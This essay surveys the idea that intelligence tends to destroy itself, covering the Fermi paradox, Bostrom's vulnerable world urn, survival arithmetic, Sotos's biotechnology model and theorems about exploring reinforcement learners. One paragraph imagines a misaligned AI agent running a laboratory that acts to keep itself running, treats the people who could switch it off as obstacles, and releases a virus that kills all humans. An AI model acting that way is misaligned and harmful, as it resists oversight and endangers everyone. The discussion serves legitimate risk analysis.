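# Creativity and self-destruction in human and artificial intelligence, and what they imply for long-term risk

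## The claim that intelligence destroys itself

The claim that intelligence destroys itself is the hypothesis that any sufficiently capable agent, human or artificial, tends eventually to bring catastrophe on itself through its inventions. Astronomers and a palaeontologist proposed early versions in the 1960s, when fear of nuclear war was widespread and the search for signals from other worlds had just begun. Philosophers have since extended the idea to inventions in general and, most recently, to artificial intelligence (AI).

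A column that NASA (2017) published on its astrobiology site gives the popular version of this claim. Its writer suggests that intelligence brings, along with creativity and prowess, "an inherent instinct for unsustainable expansion and unintentional self-destruction". The idea is unsettling because the same faculty that makes a species successful is also supposed to destroy it. The column discusses a book by the planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who does not share this view.

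An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A capable agent can reach its goals in many kinds of situation, including ones it has never met before. The claim that intelligence destroys itself is about this breadth of ability. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), a philosophical paper on the survival value of intelligence, distinguishes this breadth from specialised talents, such as the echolocation of bats, and from consciousness, which a capable agent may or may not have.

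Creativity means producing something new, surprising and useful, where "new" can mean new to the maker or new to the world. A child who works out for herself that a long pole will shift a heavy stone has made something new to her, though people have long used poles this way. A chemist who makes a molecule that has never existed before has made something new to the world. The claim requires the chemist's kind of creativity, because something that others have already made and lived with for generations is unlikely to cause an unforeseen catastrophe.

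Self-destruction means an agent, society or species bringing about its own end, whether by accident, through conflict or on purpose. Harming only others does not count, so a factory that poisons the next town has not destroyed itself.

### The four steps

Put this way, the claim is really a chain of four separate claims:

1. Capable agents invent things that are new to the world.
2. Some of these inventions can destroy the inventor.
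3. The inventor fails to foresee the danger, or foresees it and fails to hold back.
4. All this is true of nearly all capable agents, and not only of humans.

Each step in the argument that intelligence destroys itself must be true, and evidence for one step is rarely evidence for the next. For example, the atomic bomb was new to the world when physicists first tested one, and it can plausibly destroy its inventors. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, judge that the world's arsenals are still large enough to end human civilisation. But the states that own the bombs have so far not fought that war, so it is uncertain whether humans will fail to hold back. Even if they fought it tomorrow, the result would concern one species on one planet and leave open how other capable agents behave.

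The link about foresight and restraint covers two different failings. The chemists who developed the refrigerants of the last century did not know that these gases would deplete the ozone layer. Two governments in an arms race may understand their weapons perfectly well and keep building them because neither trusts the other to stop. Klotz's argument relies mostly on a lack of foresight, claiming that general intelligence lets a species change its surroundings in ways that exceed its ability to predict the results. If that is the main problem, a more intelligent agent might avoid the danger through better prediction, provided that its ability to predict grows faster than its ability to change its surroundings. Better prediction will not help much if the main problem is that nobody dares to stop first.

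The claim that nearly all capable agents share this fate is by far the most ambitious of the four, and defending it requires finding a danger in something that all capable agents have in common. Klotz finds it in the breadth of intelligence itself. The kind of abstract reasoning that gave humans quantum physics also gave them nuclear arsenals, and the genetic engineering that may cure diseases may also produce new ones. On this view, it should not matter whether the agent is made of cells or silicon. *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) instead blames intelligence in combination with aggression, territoriality and tribal loyalty, traits that humans owe to their particular evolutionary past. If so, the claim may hold only for humans, and a species with a different past might be just as inventive but much safer, perhaps because its members coordinate more easily.

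The claim also includes the qualifiers "tends to" and "nearly all", so a single species could not prove or refute it, whether it destroyed itself or lived with its inventions forever.

### Three routes to the end

One way an inventor might destroy itself is through an experiment with catastrophic effects it did not foresee. Nobody has to be hostile or even careless. The risk comes from exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, and an agent that never explores will not invent much. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), an essay on why space looks dead, mentions physics experiments that could destroy the world as something humanity might treat with special caution. Another example is the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny self-copying machines get out of control and consume everything around them.

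Intelligence could also destroy itself through conflict fought with new weapons. The inventors may understand these weapons completely, and the weapons work as intended. The destruction comes from a lack of restraint between at least two parties. A world with a single ruler and no rivals would therefore be fairly safe from destroying itself by war, but an experiment that went wrong could still destroy it.

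The remaining route is self-termination. A population might agree to have no more children. A machine might reason that it can best serve its goal by switching itself off, or its designers might have built it to stop, as with a program that shuts down when its task is finished. Self-termination has the loosest connection with creativity, because an agent can stop existing without inventing anything. It supports the claim only when the agent's capability, or something the agent has invented, leads to it.

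Real scenarios do not always fall neatly under one heading. Stevens and colleagues asked what traces a dead civilisation might leave for astronomers to find, and so they needed a list of ways to die. They kept only scenarios that are self-inflicted, technologically plausible and total. Four survived:

- nuclear war between powers that can each destroy the other
- a biological or chemical agent designed to kill
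- a technological disaster such as grey goo
- excessive pollution of the planet, its star or the space between the planets

Stevens and colleagues left out asteroid impacts and dangerous stellar outbursts, which can happen to a planet without intelligent life. The war counts as conflict. So does the engineered virus, at least as they describe it, since they have biological warfare in mind. But if the same virus escaped from a laboratory that was only studying it, that would be an accident. The route depends on how the disaster happens, and the technology may be identical in both cases.

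Pollution is hard to classify because its cause changes over time. It begins as something like an experimental accident, when people burn a fuel or spray a chemical without knowing its long-term effects. When they continue after the damage has been measured, ignorance no longer explains the pollution. It has become a failure of restraint, often combined with a dispute over who should pay for stopping.

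### Three possible victims

It also matters whether the victim is the agent itself, its makers, or the whole civilisation around them. This causes little confusion with human inventors. A chemist who blows up her own laboratory destroys herself and perhaps a few colleagues, while a nuclear war destroys inventors and bystanders together. With artificial intelligence, we need to distinguish between the possible victims because an AI inventor has makers of its own.

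An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a laboratory robot, to pursue a goal over many steps. Today's agents are usually built on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from huge amounts of it. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Suppose that a company puts a misaligned AI agent in charge of an automated laboratory. The agent acts to keep itself running, treats the people who could switch it off as an obstacle, and releases a virus that kills every human. The power stations stay on, robots do the repairs, and the agent continues its work. Humans brought this catastrophe on themselves by building the agent, but the agent has not destroyed itself, because it is still running. The case would therefore not count as an example of an *artificial* agent destroying itself. It would count as one if the agent had also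 wrecked the power supply it depended on.

Hanson thought that small, self-reproducing machine intelligences would make good space travellers. The machines could therefore keep spreading after their makers died, and an astronomer on another planet might not notice that the makers were gone.

Existential risk is the usual name for the largest of these dangers, those that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would count even if some people survived. Existential risk overlaps with self-destruction, but some existential risks, such as a large asteroid, are not self-inflicted. Some self-destruction also poses no existential risk, as when an AI agent deletes the files it runs on.

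### How the idea developed

In 1961, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that progress in science and technology would lead inevitably to complete destruction and biological degeneration, according to *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020). *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, was mainly about how unlikely evolution is to produce anything like humans again. But Janković and colleagues also credit Simpson as the first to argue that human-type intelligence might, in the long run, be a serious handicap to the survival of its owners, with global nuclear war as his example.

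Two years later, *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), a book by the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii that Carl Sagan had enlarged to about twice its original length, made a proposal similar to von Hoerner's. Both Shklovskii and von Hoerner grew disenchanted with the search for alien signals and came to explain the lack of them by supposing that civilisations annihilate themselves soon after discovering nuclear energy. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) points out that if this explains the silence, humanity too is overwhelmingly likely to destroy itself.

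The claim that intelligence destroys itself was an attempt to solve the Fermi paradox. Technological life seems as though it should arise and spread fairly easily, since suitable planets seem plentiful and there has been ample time for somebody to send signals or probes. Yet we have found no sign of anyone. This would make sense if civilisations were short-lived, and the length of time a civilisation remains detectable is accordingly the last factor in the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many civilisations we might hear from.

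Hanson gave the puzzle a more general form. Dead matter must pass through a long series of steps to become a civilisation that spreads through space: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, cells, sex, tool-using animals with large brains, and so on up to the present and beyond. Since nobody seems to have reached the end, at least one of these steps must be extremely hard. Hanson called whatever makes the whole process so improbable the Great Filter. The silence is nothing to worry about if humanity is already past the hard steps, but if one still lies ahead, humanity should take nuclear war and ecological collapse more seriously than it otherwise would. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in the early biological steps, so he belongs in this history more for his question than for any belief that intelligence is doomed.

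The philosopher Nick Bostrom moved the discussion from astronomy to invention. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

In 2026 Klotz extended the argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thinking. Klotz doubts that the right goals would be enough to make such an AI safe, whereas most writers on AI risk worry about misalignment and hope that they would be. In Klotz's interpretation, the evolutionary record offers no good evidence that general intelligence helps a species to last, and humans have used theirs to create several threats to their own existence. Klotz calls this the existential risk paradox. An AI with general intelligence would have the same liability, even if it faithfully wanted what its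 makers wanted, and it might reach the dangerous stage much faster than humans did. Klotz concludes that those who want to build such an AI should have to show that the danger is manageable, but does not predict that humanity is doomed or demand that AI research end.

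## Models of invention as a repeated gamble

Some philosophers and scientists treat invention as a gamble that a society repeats many times, with a small chance of catastrophe each time. Their models show what follows from a given level of danger, and in particular when small risks add up to near-certain ruin. They cannot show how dangerous real inventions are, because the modeller has to assume the level of danger.

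### Bostrom's urn

The best-known model of this gamble is the urn in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Each ball in the urn is a possible idea, discovery or invention, which can be an ideology or institution as well as a machine. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and black ones destroy their makers. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because nobody can un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he attributes this to luck rather than care.

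His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
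- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but humanity could survive it, so the hypothesis could be true of a species that never destroys itself. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not think it would mean that we are doomed, since a society might restrict technology, change people's motives, police them much more closely or adopt global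 governance.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which an invention could devastate the world, and gives each a number and an imaginary example.

Type 1 is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that one could instead be made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens. A more destructive weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

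Type 2a is "safe first strike", in which powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped ensure that either superpower could retaliate after an attack. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and come through fairly well. Fear of the other side could have been enough to start a war, even if neither government wanted one.

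In type 2b, "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No single driver or factory owner could cause this disaster, and each has little reason to stop contributing to it.

Type 0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

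Bostrom reserves type 0 for bad luck. Suppose the makers of the first atomic bomb had known of a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. He would classify this as type 2a, because rivalry led them to run the test. In a type 0 case, even people who trusted each other completely would have gone ahead, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

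The unforeseen accident, or type 0, is therefore the purest case of the claim that intelligence destroys itself. It requires only an agent that experiments without fully understanding the world, which describes every agent that has something left to learn. Easy nukes, by contrast, are a problem only if somebody wants to use them, and a safe first strike requires a rival. Because a danger that everyone could see in advance would not be type 0, it is hard to find evidence that such an accident lies ahead.

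### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that a society carries out a series of risky trials, and let p₁ be the chance that the first one ends in catastrophe, p₂ the chance that the second one does if the society survived the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n trials is

S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each trial carries a 0.1% risk of destroying the society, its chance of surviving n trials is 0.999ⁿ. That chance is about 50% after 693 trials, about 37% after 1,000, less than 1% after 5,000, and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

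A smaller risk only postpones this outcome. At a risk of one in a million per trial, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 693,000 trials. Any constant risk above zero multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor below 1 at each trial, so that chance approaches zero as the trials continue.

The only way to keep taking risks for ever and have a real chance of survival is for the risks to shrink fast enough. If no single trial is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. This follows from two simple inequalities:

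- 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), so the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero.
- For any p up to one half, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p). If the sum is finite, the risks must eventually stay below one half, and all the later trials together then leave a chance above zero. The earlier trials cannot bring it down to zero, because there are finitely many of them and none was certain to be fatal.

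For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each invention (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on), the risks of an endless series of inventions add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%.

Even if the risk of each experiment falls towards zero, a society that keeps experimenting will eventually be ruined if the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the risk again starts at 1 in 100, but then falls to 1 in 101, 1 in 102, 1 in 103 and so on. The chance of surviving n experiments is then 99/(99 + n), which is 50% after 99 experiments and 1% after 9,801, and approaches zero as the experiments continue.

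A society that stopped inventing after a hundred trials, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying it, would have a 90% chance of survival, but only if the danger comes from the trials themselves. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, distinguishes "transition risk", which comes from introducing a new technology, from "state risk", which comes from living with existing technologies. A nuclear arsenal, for example, is dangerous every year even if nobody invents anything again. A society that freezes its technology while it has such an arsenal faces a constant hazard rate, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually. A newer version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes much of the economic literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

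*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same distinction to the development of AI. It adds up the hazard over the whole period of development to get a total, H, which gives a chance of survival of e^(−H). In its reference scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and half of that hazard is state risk. Slower progress increases state risk because it means more months at each level of capability, but it doesn't change the risk of each step forward. Removing all of the state risk would halve H but lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 50%, because the chance of survival depends exponentially on H.

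### Sotos's model of biotechnology

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put numbers into this kind of formula. He is a physician, and he was worried that tools for curing genetic disease would also let many people make a self-replicating agent, such as an engineered virus, that could end civilisation. His model has only two parameters. E is the number of actors who have the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

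C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is an exponential curve with a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) years and a mean of about 1/(E × P). A civilisation counts as ended when it can no longer communicate with other stars, even if it has not gone extinct. P covers every reason an actor might release the agent, including hatred, mental illness and incompetence, so the model combines easy nukes with accidents.

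Sotos sets E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how large E could become through biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. The table shows the results of his formula for different values. The row with 180,000 actors combines his PubMed count with a value of P that he uses elsewhere.

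| Actors (E) | Yearly chance per actor (P) | Time until the risk reaches 1% | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 14 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 months | 39 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 days | 8 months |

Sotos describes how there could come to be a million actors. He imagines that hospitals will one day employ people to write genetic programs for individual cancer patients and package them in viruses. If the whole world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, about a million people might be engineering viruses every working day. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten years, each person's chance of causing a release would have to be under one in a billion per year, a level of reliability that Sotos doubts human nature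 allows.

However, the values of P are guesses, and the PubMed count only estimates how many people might be able to use a civilisation-ending technique if somebody discovered one. Sotos admits that far fewer people engineer organisms today. The model is therefore useful for working out how careful people would have to be if such a technique existed and were widely available, but not for predicting whether civilisation has 39 years left or 700.

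Sotos also gives a reason why the danger might be common to all technological species, as it must be for the claim that intelligence destroys itself to hold. Anything that evolved must pass on information to its descendants, and no process for doing this is perfect. A species that wants to survive will therefore want to repair its genetic diseases, and a tool that can repair genes can also damage them. This is a plausible argument that other species would develop biotechnology. But whether they would misuse it depends on P, and Sotos concedes that nobody can work out an alien species' P from first principles.

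### How the lifetimes change

Sotos treats better defences as a reduction in E, because an actor whose virus everyone can resist no longer has the means to end civilisation. In the model it makes no difference whether E falls because of a vaccine or because fewer people have access to the equipment. Cutting E to a tenth raises the median lifetime tenfold, for instance from 700 to 7,000 years, while doubling E halves it. Steady growth in E shortens the lifetime more than a single doubling does. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

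A single improvement in defence lowers the hazard but leaves it constant afterwards, so ruin is still certain eventually. With one remaining actor and a P of one in ten million, though, the median lifetime is about seven million years.

Continual improvement has a much greater effect. Suppose a civilisation has 10,000 actors and a P of one in ten million, and E halves every century without end. The yearly risks then have a finite sum, and the chance that the civilisation never destroys itself in this way is about 87%. If E halves only every thousand years, the chance is about 24%.

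Would defences really keep improving? Sotos offers several reasons for doubt:

- Each kind of attack may need its own defence. If there are a million possible attacks and each takes a year to counter, civilisation stays exposed for a million years.
- Inventing a remedy is not enough. Somebody must also detect the outbreak, test the remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the agent takes hold.
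- Some attacks may have no possible defence, for example if they exploit the way that all cells respond to their surroundings.

These are good reasons to think that E will not fall to zero soon, but they don't support the assumption behind the long lifetimes in the table, which is that E will stay constant for thousands of years.

The assumption that the first release always ends civilisation matters even more. Sotos built on an earlier model by Cooper (2013), who imagined ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. In Cooper's model, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average. With the same population and probability, Sotos's formula gives civilisation about nine hours. In Cooper's model, each plague also kills potential attackers, and the survivors multiply again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) likewise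 models civilisations that can collapse and recover. It finds that how fast a civilisation uses up its resources is one of the two inputs that most affect how it fares. Collapse is still harmful when a civilisation can recover, but we cannot treat every catastrophe as the last one.

Sotos also calls his short lifetimes a best case for any given average P, since a few unusually dangerous actors would shorten them further. This is true of differences between actors within one civilisation, but uncertainty about the hazard to the civilisation as a whole raises the chance of lasting a long time. Suppose the total hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% a year or zero, an average of 0.1%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then at least 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is zero. If the hazard were known to be 0.1% every year, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

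### Inventions as antidotes

Inventions are not independent draws from an urn, because past inventions can make the next one safer or more dangerous. The survival formula still holds if each p is the chance of catastrophe given everything the society has survived so far, but the dependence matters when estimating each p.

Bostrom recognises that the simple urn is unrealistic. He suggests that the balls might have different textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that one discovery leads to others. Vulnerabilities can also close. If somebody found a cheap way to stop nuclear explosions from doing much damage, easy nukes would no longer threaten civilisation.

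*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's paper, gives this point much more weight. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system could each disarm an engineered virus. If such an antidote came first, the virus would never have been a black ball. The essay therefore recommends that many people invent many things quickly. Drawing several balls at once makes it more likely that a danger and its antidote come out together, and faster progress shortens the gap when they don't.

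This only works if every danger has an antidote that arrives in time. With one danger and one antidote in random order, the antidote comes first half of the time. With ten dangers that each need their own antidote, the chance that every antidote comes before its danger is only about 1 in 1,000. In the essay's defense, a society often has some time to find an antidote after a danger appears, but that depends on the danger. It may have years to respond to a new weapon, but it would have no time to respond to a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

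### Where the hazard rate comes from

In December 2022 the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that methods of attack develop faster than methods of defence, and that once a small group can destroy the species, "sooner or later they will". This again assumes a constant hazard rate. If the chance of ruin per year never falls, ruin is eventually certain, so the assumption already contains the conclusion. Whether ruin is in fact certain depends on whether the chance falls, and how fast.

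Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to derive how the hazard rate changes over time from economic behaviour instead of assuming it. In their model, new technology raises the hazard rate, but a society can lower it by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society gives up little because it needs the consumption. As it becomes richer, extra consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more, so it spends more on safety. As a result, the hazard rate rises at first and later falls.

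In their simulation, the hazard rate starts at about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If the rate stayed at 0.1% instead, the present would look the same, but only 37% of societies would last a thousand years and none would last forever.

The hopeful result depends on two conditions. It must be possible to reduce the hazard as technology advances without cutting consumption, and the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. If that value falls more slowly, the hazard rate either levels off above zero or declines roughly like 1 in 100, 1 in 101, 1 in 102, and in either case catastrophe is certain. The model also assumes a planner who makes sensible decisions for everyone, which Bostrom thinks the world lacks. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version, points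 out that survival prospects depend heavily on the equation for the hazard rate, for which there is little empirical evidence.

Other equations give the opposite result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world transformed by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version the hazard rate grows with the logarithm of consumption, and in another it rises towards a fixed ceiling. If consumption keeps growing, the risks add up to infinity in both versions, so extinction is eventually certain. Economists also use hazard rates to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers, as Clancy does in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The reliability of those results also depends on the accuracy of the rates.

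We might estimate the hazard rate from the fact that humanity has survived so far. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, an online essay, does this with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has never happened in n trials, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one. The chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is then m/(n + m + 1). The estimate depends on what counts as a draw, which nobody knows. If humanity has drawn one ball a year for 10,000 years, the risk of extinction in the next century is 1%. If we count only the last 250 years, it is 28%. It rises to 62% if each year of each person's life counts as a draw, and to 90% if each billion dollars of economic output does.

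The essay advises against taking the model too literally, and the range from 1% to 90% supports that advice. Laplace's rule also makes eventual ruin certain, because the risk falls as 1/(n + 2), too slowly for its sum to be finite. One commenter on the essay would instead give some probability to the urn having no black balls, which leaves a nonzero chance of surviving for ever. The commenter also raises the problem of observer selection. If the true risk had been 10% a year for 250 years, almost no civilisations would be left, but the survivors would apply Laplace's rule to their catastrophe-free record and put next year's risk at 0.4%.

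## Theorems and arguments about whether an artificial agent would endanger itself

In the urn model and similar models, the modeller chooses the level of danger. Other arguments are about whether learning by trial, maximising a reward or being able to rewrite its own program would tend to make an agent destroy itself. Most of these arguments concern idealised artificial agents, because a mathematician can define such an agent exactly and prove things about it.

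### The curiosity theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved the result closest to the claim that intelligence destroys itself. It concerns reinforcement learners, programs that repeatedly choose an action, receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and try to collect as much reward as they can. A learner does not know its world in advance, so it has to explore. Cohen and colleagues did not assume, as much of the theory in this field does, that a learner can always get from any situation to any other and so recover from every mistake.

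They asked what happens to an "asymptotically optimal" learner. In every world that a computer could simulate, such a learner must eventually do about as well as possible from its position at that time. This standard is modest because past mistakes don't count against the learner. A learner that has fallen into an inescapable pit counts as optimal once it does as well as possible there.

Imagine a room with a button and a lever. Pressing the button earns a reward of 0.6 every time. Pulling the lever earns nothing and has a 1% chance of electrocuting the learner, after which it will never earn anything again. The best plan is to press the button for ever and leave the lever alone. But an asymptotically optimal learner cannot settle for this plan, for the following reasons:

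1. Suppose the learner never pulls the lever. Everything it sees would then be the same in another room, where the first pull brings the maximum reward of 1 for ever. In that room the learner would keep earning 0.6 when it could have had 1, so it would not be optimal there. A learner that must do well in both rooms has to pull the lever.
2. Suppose it pulls the lever once, nothing happens, and it never pulls again. It would then do badly in a room where the reward comes on the second pull. The same problem arises with a room where the reward comes on the thousandth pull, or the millionth. As long as it is alive, the learner has to keep coming back to the lever.
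3. The chance of surviving n pulls is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 pulls and 1% after 458. Since the pulls never stop, the learner is certain to die eventually.

Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma extends the argument about repeated pulls to any plan that a computer could follow, of any length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The learner must carry out each of these plans infinitely often.

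The lemma depends on the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the real world earns close to the maximum reward forever. The room satisfies this assumption because the learner never averages a reward of more than 0.6. If the button gave a reward of 1 every time, no other room could give more, so the learner could ignore the lever.

The full theorem covers any event, not only death. If the learner keeps getting chances to cause an event, and each chance has at least some fixed positive probability of success, the event will happen with probability 1. Otherwise, the chances stop coming and the event becomes inaccessible. The paper calls a learner that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". It compares this learner to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves, so somebody who has lost every such capacity has lost many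 others too.

But incapacitation may be better than it sounds. Suppose the room also has a switch that permanently cuts the power to the lever. The learner has to try the switch too, and if it does so before the lever kills it, it will be safe for ever. A civilisation that had locked away every means of destroying itself would be incapacitated in the same sense. The theorem does not establish which of these outcomes is more likely.

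### What the theorem leaves out

Asymptotic optimality prevents the learner from acting on what it knows about danger. The learner may be almost sure that the lever is deadly, perhaps because it has watched another robot die. But it can't leave the lever alone on those grounds, because it must do well in every world that a computer could simulate, including one where the next pull is wonderful. A real agent need not accept such a demanding standard. One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

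Some ideal agents, such as AIXI, behave more like this child. AIXI considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises its expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when exploration no longer raises its expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen with a simplified agent that chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the doubtful action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 25% probability to the doubtful action giving 1 from the very first step, and 50% to it never doing so. At the start, trying the doubtful action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns only a 1 in 103 chance to the action ever giving a reward. Another try would lower its expected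 value to at most 0.455, so it sticks with the safe action.

The theorem also does not imply when the catastrophe would happen. If the learner pulled the lever only on turns 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would still pull infinitely often, but the 69th pull would come on turn 10⁶⁹. A civilisation could end for some other reason long before then.

Still, several existing designs fall under the theorem. The Thompson sampling agent, for example, picks a possible world at random according to the probability it assigns to each, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Eventually it will pick a world in which pulling a certain lever has wonderful results, and it will pull the lever. The theorem would also apply more closely to humanity if inventors collectively tried everything, even though each of them is fairly cautious. Whether they do depends on people and institutions,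 so it can't be deduced from the theorem.

### Caution and the mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the action. It does this less often over time, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

In tests, Mentee moved through a simulated ten-by-ten grid where some squares gave rewards and others were inescapable traps with a reward of −30 on every later step. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps, and on average it did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it could still walk into a trap while acting on its own if it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had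 seen.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a cautious agent. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

Suppose such an agent must choose permanently between a button that it knows will pay 0.6 and a lever. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the lever pays 0.9, a 6% chance that the lever kills, and a 4% chance that it does nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose the lever, which is worth 0.81 on average. A 95% pessimist has to consider the deadly lever to cover 95% of its belief, so it chooses the button. An 85% pessimist would consider only the good lever, so it would choose the lever.

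Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers never thought of the event or could not describe it. Their argument compares the true model of the world with a second model that is identical except that all reward ends permanently once the event happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two models, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always considers the second one too. It therefore assigns no value to any action that would cause the event, and does something else or asks its mentor.

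The proof mirrors that of the curiosity theorem, but with an imaginary doom behind the untried lever instead of an imaginary heaven. Experience cannot refute either possibility until somebody pulls the lever, so the agent's behavior depends on which one its design makes it take seriously.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how pessimistic the agent is. Let β be the share of belief that it covers, and let q be the probability that it gives to the doomsday twin at the start. The chance that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

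1 − (1 − β)/q

If q is 1 in 1,000, a β of 99.999% gives a chance of at least 99%, but a β of 99% gives no guarantee, so the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic to avoid a catastrophe it considers unlikely.

This caution also makes the agent less creative, because it tends to leave anything new to its mentor. The proof applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so it covers the first cure for a disease as well as the first engineered plague. The agent can still outperform its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although the reward is 1 for heads and only 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often. A capable agent can therefore avoid destroying itself, but partly by giving up the kind of invention that was thought to make it dangerous.

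The mentor demonstrates actions that are safe enough to copy, which the agent could not discover alone without risking its own destruction. The mentor doesn't have to be brilliant or recognise every danger, as long as it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. A civilisation inventing things for the first time has no such mentor, unless another civilisation has already survived the same inventions and is willing to help.

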